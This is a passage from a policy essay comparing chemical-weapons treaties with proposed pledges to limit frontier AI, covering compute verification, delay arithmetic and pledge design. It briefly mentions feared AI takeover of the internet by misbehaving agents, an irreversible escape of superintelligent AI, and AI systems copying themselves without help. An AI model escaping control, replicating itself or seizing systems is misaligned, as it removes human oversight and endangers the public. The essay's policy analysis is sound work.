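The timescales for AI are also much shorter. The CWC came 67 years after the Protocol. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Amodei feared in September that within six to twelve months a group of misbehaving agents could take over much of the internet, and he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks. A pledge that delayed fuller limits on AI by two years would therefore be a serious failure.

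Private companies hold most AI technology, whereas governments owned the gas arsenals and decided when to use them. The chemical industry supported the CWC in the late 1980s partly because poison gas was not its business, but AI companies would be accepting limits on their main product. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) questions whether AI companies should regulate themselves at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sinha adds that a law requiring certificates for advanced models may lock in the lead of the companies that are ahead when it passes.

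Countries that are behind have the same suspicion. The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's September essay, which also urged tighter controls on chip exports, a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China (Chen, *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*). In 1925 the Turkish delegate objected to a ban on gas exports for similar reasons, and the delegates avoided the problem by banning use for everyone. A fuller limit on AI can't avoid it so easily, because it would have to specify who may build what.

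Finally, armies had gassed more than a million people by 1925, and voters knew veterans who had suffered from it. AI has caused nothing comparable. The Protocol's clause on bacteriological weapons shows that governments can ban something before anyone has used it on a large scale. But governments gave up biological weapons easily because few soldiers wanted them, and almost every large company and army now wants AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, acknowledges this difficulty. It says that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons contains an existing threat, while the draft aims to stop one from arising.

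### Is computing power easier to check than chemicals?

Many proposals would limit the computing power that a developer can use to train a model. In one respect this is a better target than chlorine, which is cheap and has many civilian users. A handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Training the largest models takes many thousands of these chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph such a site during construction, so other governments would usually have some warning. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site would take twelve.

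But knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are being used for. Sinha points out that a data centre training an AI system's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests for a similar reason. Later agreements could cap nuclear missiles because satellites could count them. The people using the chips also may not own them. The American restrictions of 16 November covered foreign data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

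In 1932 the League's experts faced a choice between limiting total chemical capacity and judging each government's intentions. AI pledges pose a similar choice. A cap on the total number of chips would be fairly easy to check but would hold back everyone, including hospitals and software firms. A cap on the size of a single training run would interfere less, but somebody would have to see inside the data centre to check it.

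Researchers have suggested technical ways around this. In one scheme, treaty members would jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI hardware, so any member could stop the others by withholding its key. Finke hopes for such a system but assumes in his main analysis that governments will not have it. In that case, the main reason to comply is the loss of reputation from breaking the pledge. The employees also concede in their statement that the tools for deliberately slowing the whole industry do not yet exist.

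Any fixed limit on computing power would also weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could stay within the limit and build a model that would have needed eight times the permitted amount at the start. A limit on kilograms of nerve agent doesn't weaken in this way, because a kilogram of sarin is as deadly now as it was in 1938. Chips are probably easier to count than chemicals, but a count of chips is weaker evidence of what a developer can build, and inspectors would have to revise the limit regularly.

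### How growth raises the cost of delay

The earlier break-even sum assumed that a weapon does the same harm every year. AI is spreading and becoming more capable, so the harm may grow. Suppose that it starts at 100 units in the first year and doubles annually, and that full limits would end it after five years. The total is then

100 + 200 + 400 + 800 + 1,600 = 3,100.

If a narrow pledge delays the limits by two years and does nothing else, the two extra years add harm of 3,200 and 6,400, bringing the total to 12,700. The delay causes about three times as much harm as the first five years together. To break even, the pledge has to cut the harm in every year by about 76 per cent. If the harm were the same every year, a cut of 29 per cent would be enough.

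If harm grows by a fraction *g* each year, the cut needed is

1 − [(1 + *g*)^(wait without the pledge) − 1] ÷ [(1 + *g*)^(wait with the pledge) − 1].

The table applies this to a wait of five years without the pledge. All the figures are invented.

| Yearly growth in harm | Cut needed if the pledge causes a one-year delay | Cut needed if it causes a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 per cent | 29 per cent |
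| 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 37 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 51 per cent | 76 per cent |

Growth in harm matters even more over long periods. In the earlier example, a pledge that stretched the wait from 50 to 67 years had to cut constant harm by 25 per cent. If the harm had grown by 10 per cent a year, the required cut would have been 80 per cent. Adding two years to a 50-year wait makes little difference when harm is constant. But if harm doubles every year, most of the damage happens at the end, so two more years add a great deal of harm however long the wait already was.

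By the same arithmetic, a pledge that brings full limits closer can prevent much of the harm. Shortening the five-year wait by one year would prevent 1,600 of the 3,100 units, or about half, compared with a fifth if harm were constant. A pledge that delays full limits can offset the delay by slowing the growth in harm. If it reduced that growth from 100 to 50 per cent a year, seven years of harm would come to about 3,200 units, almost the same as five years without the pledge.

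Nobody knows the real rate of growth. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, but one year's count doesn't show a trend or how serious each incident was. The sum also treats harm as cumulative, while the draft treaty rests on the fear that a single escape of superintelligent AI could be irreversible. Someone who shares that fear would care most about whether a pledge lengthens the period in which such an escape could happen.

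### What to put into a narrow pledge

The history supports five features for narrow pledges, though most of them remain untested for AI.

The Protocol contained no promise to negotiate on production, and the BWC's promise to negotiate on chemical weapons had no deadline. Ozone negotiators set a target of 1987 and met it. A narrow AI pledge should therefore include a binding duty to keep negotiating, with a deadline. The experts on autonomous weapons have two years to write an instrument, but no government has to accept the result. A deadline also needs government support, as the red lines campaign has found.

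The date should apply to the talks, not the restriction. Finke warns that if developers expect a limit to expire, they will use the time to prepare for a rush. His own proposal carries some of this risk. Limits on computing power would apply from the start, and a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing them. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. Nobody has tried this approach for AI. It reverses the order of the ozone treaties, which began with research and added cuts later.

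One party's breach should not automatically release the others. Under the British reservation of 1930, a gas attack by an enemy's ally could have ended Britain's obligations immediately. The BWC requires a member to give three months' notice before leaving and to explain its reasons to the Security Council. Finke notes that no state has ever used this clause, but that is only weak evidence that it works, because the Soviet Union stayed in the treaty and cheated. Still, a notice period gives the other members time to check the facts and talk.

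For AI, Finke suggests four months' notice of withdrawal, based on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data centre. He would prefer no withdrawal clause at all if every country capable of leading in AI had joined. Existing company policies are more like the reservations of 1925. Nobody has tested a notice period in a race this fast.

Ethiopia had no official investigators to confirm its reports of gas, while UN experts confirmed Iraq's attacks because Iran let them in. An AI pledge should name an investigator in advance and guarantee access. The evaluators now working inside AI companies are a partial test of this, but Sinha points out that the companies invite and hire them, whereas bank examiners work for the regulator. The US government's AI testing centre could be a more independent alternative, and IFP, an American think tank, recommends giving it at least 84 million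 dollars a year. No such body can yet inspect laboratories in both the United States and China. The investigator's findings should not trigger retaliation by themselves. In the Second World War, governments avoided a gas war partly by ignoring doubtful reports.

The failure to list war gases in 1925 is a reason to define forbidden activities by their purpose, as the BWC and the CWC later did. This should work for deliberate misuse, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. It works badly for accidents and loss of control, because the developer has no harmful purpose. The BWC's test of quantity doesn't help much either, since a single copy of a model can serve millions of lawful users and one attacker. Finke considers limits based on what a system can do, such as copying itself without help, but finds no definition of such abilities that developers could not get around. A pledge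 would probably need to define misuse by purpose and development by scale or ability, though defining development this way is largely untested.

Lastly, a pledge should contain nothing that makes a buildup look like compliance. The right to retaliate with gas gave governments a respectable reason to stockpile it. A clause that frees a company from its promise when its lead is too small gives it a similar reason to race ahead. The draft treaty avoids this by banning the development of superintelligence outright, but no government has adopted it. The statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons has no such clause either, but it required so little of them that it has not yet shown that a pledge without one can survive real competition.
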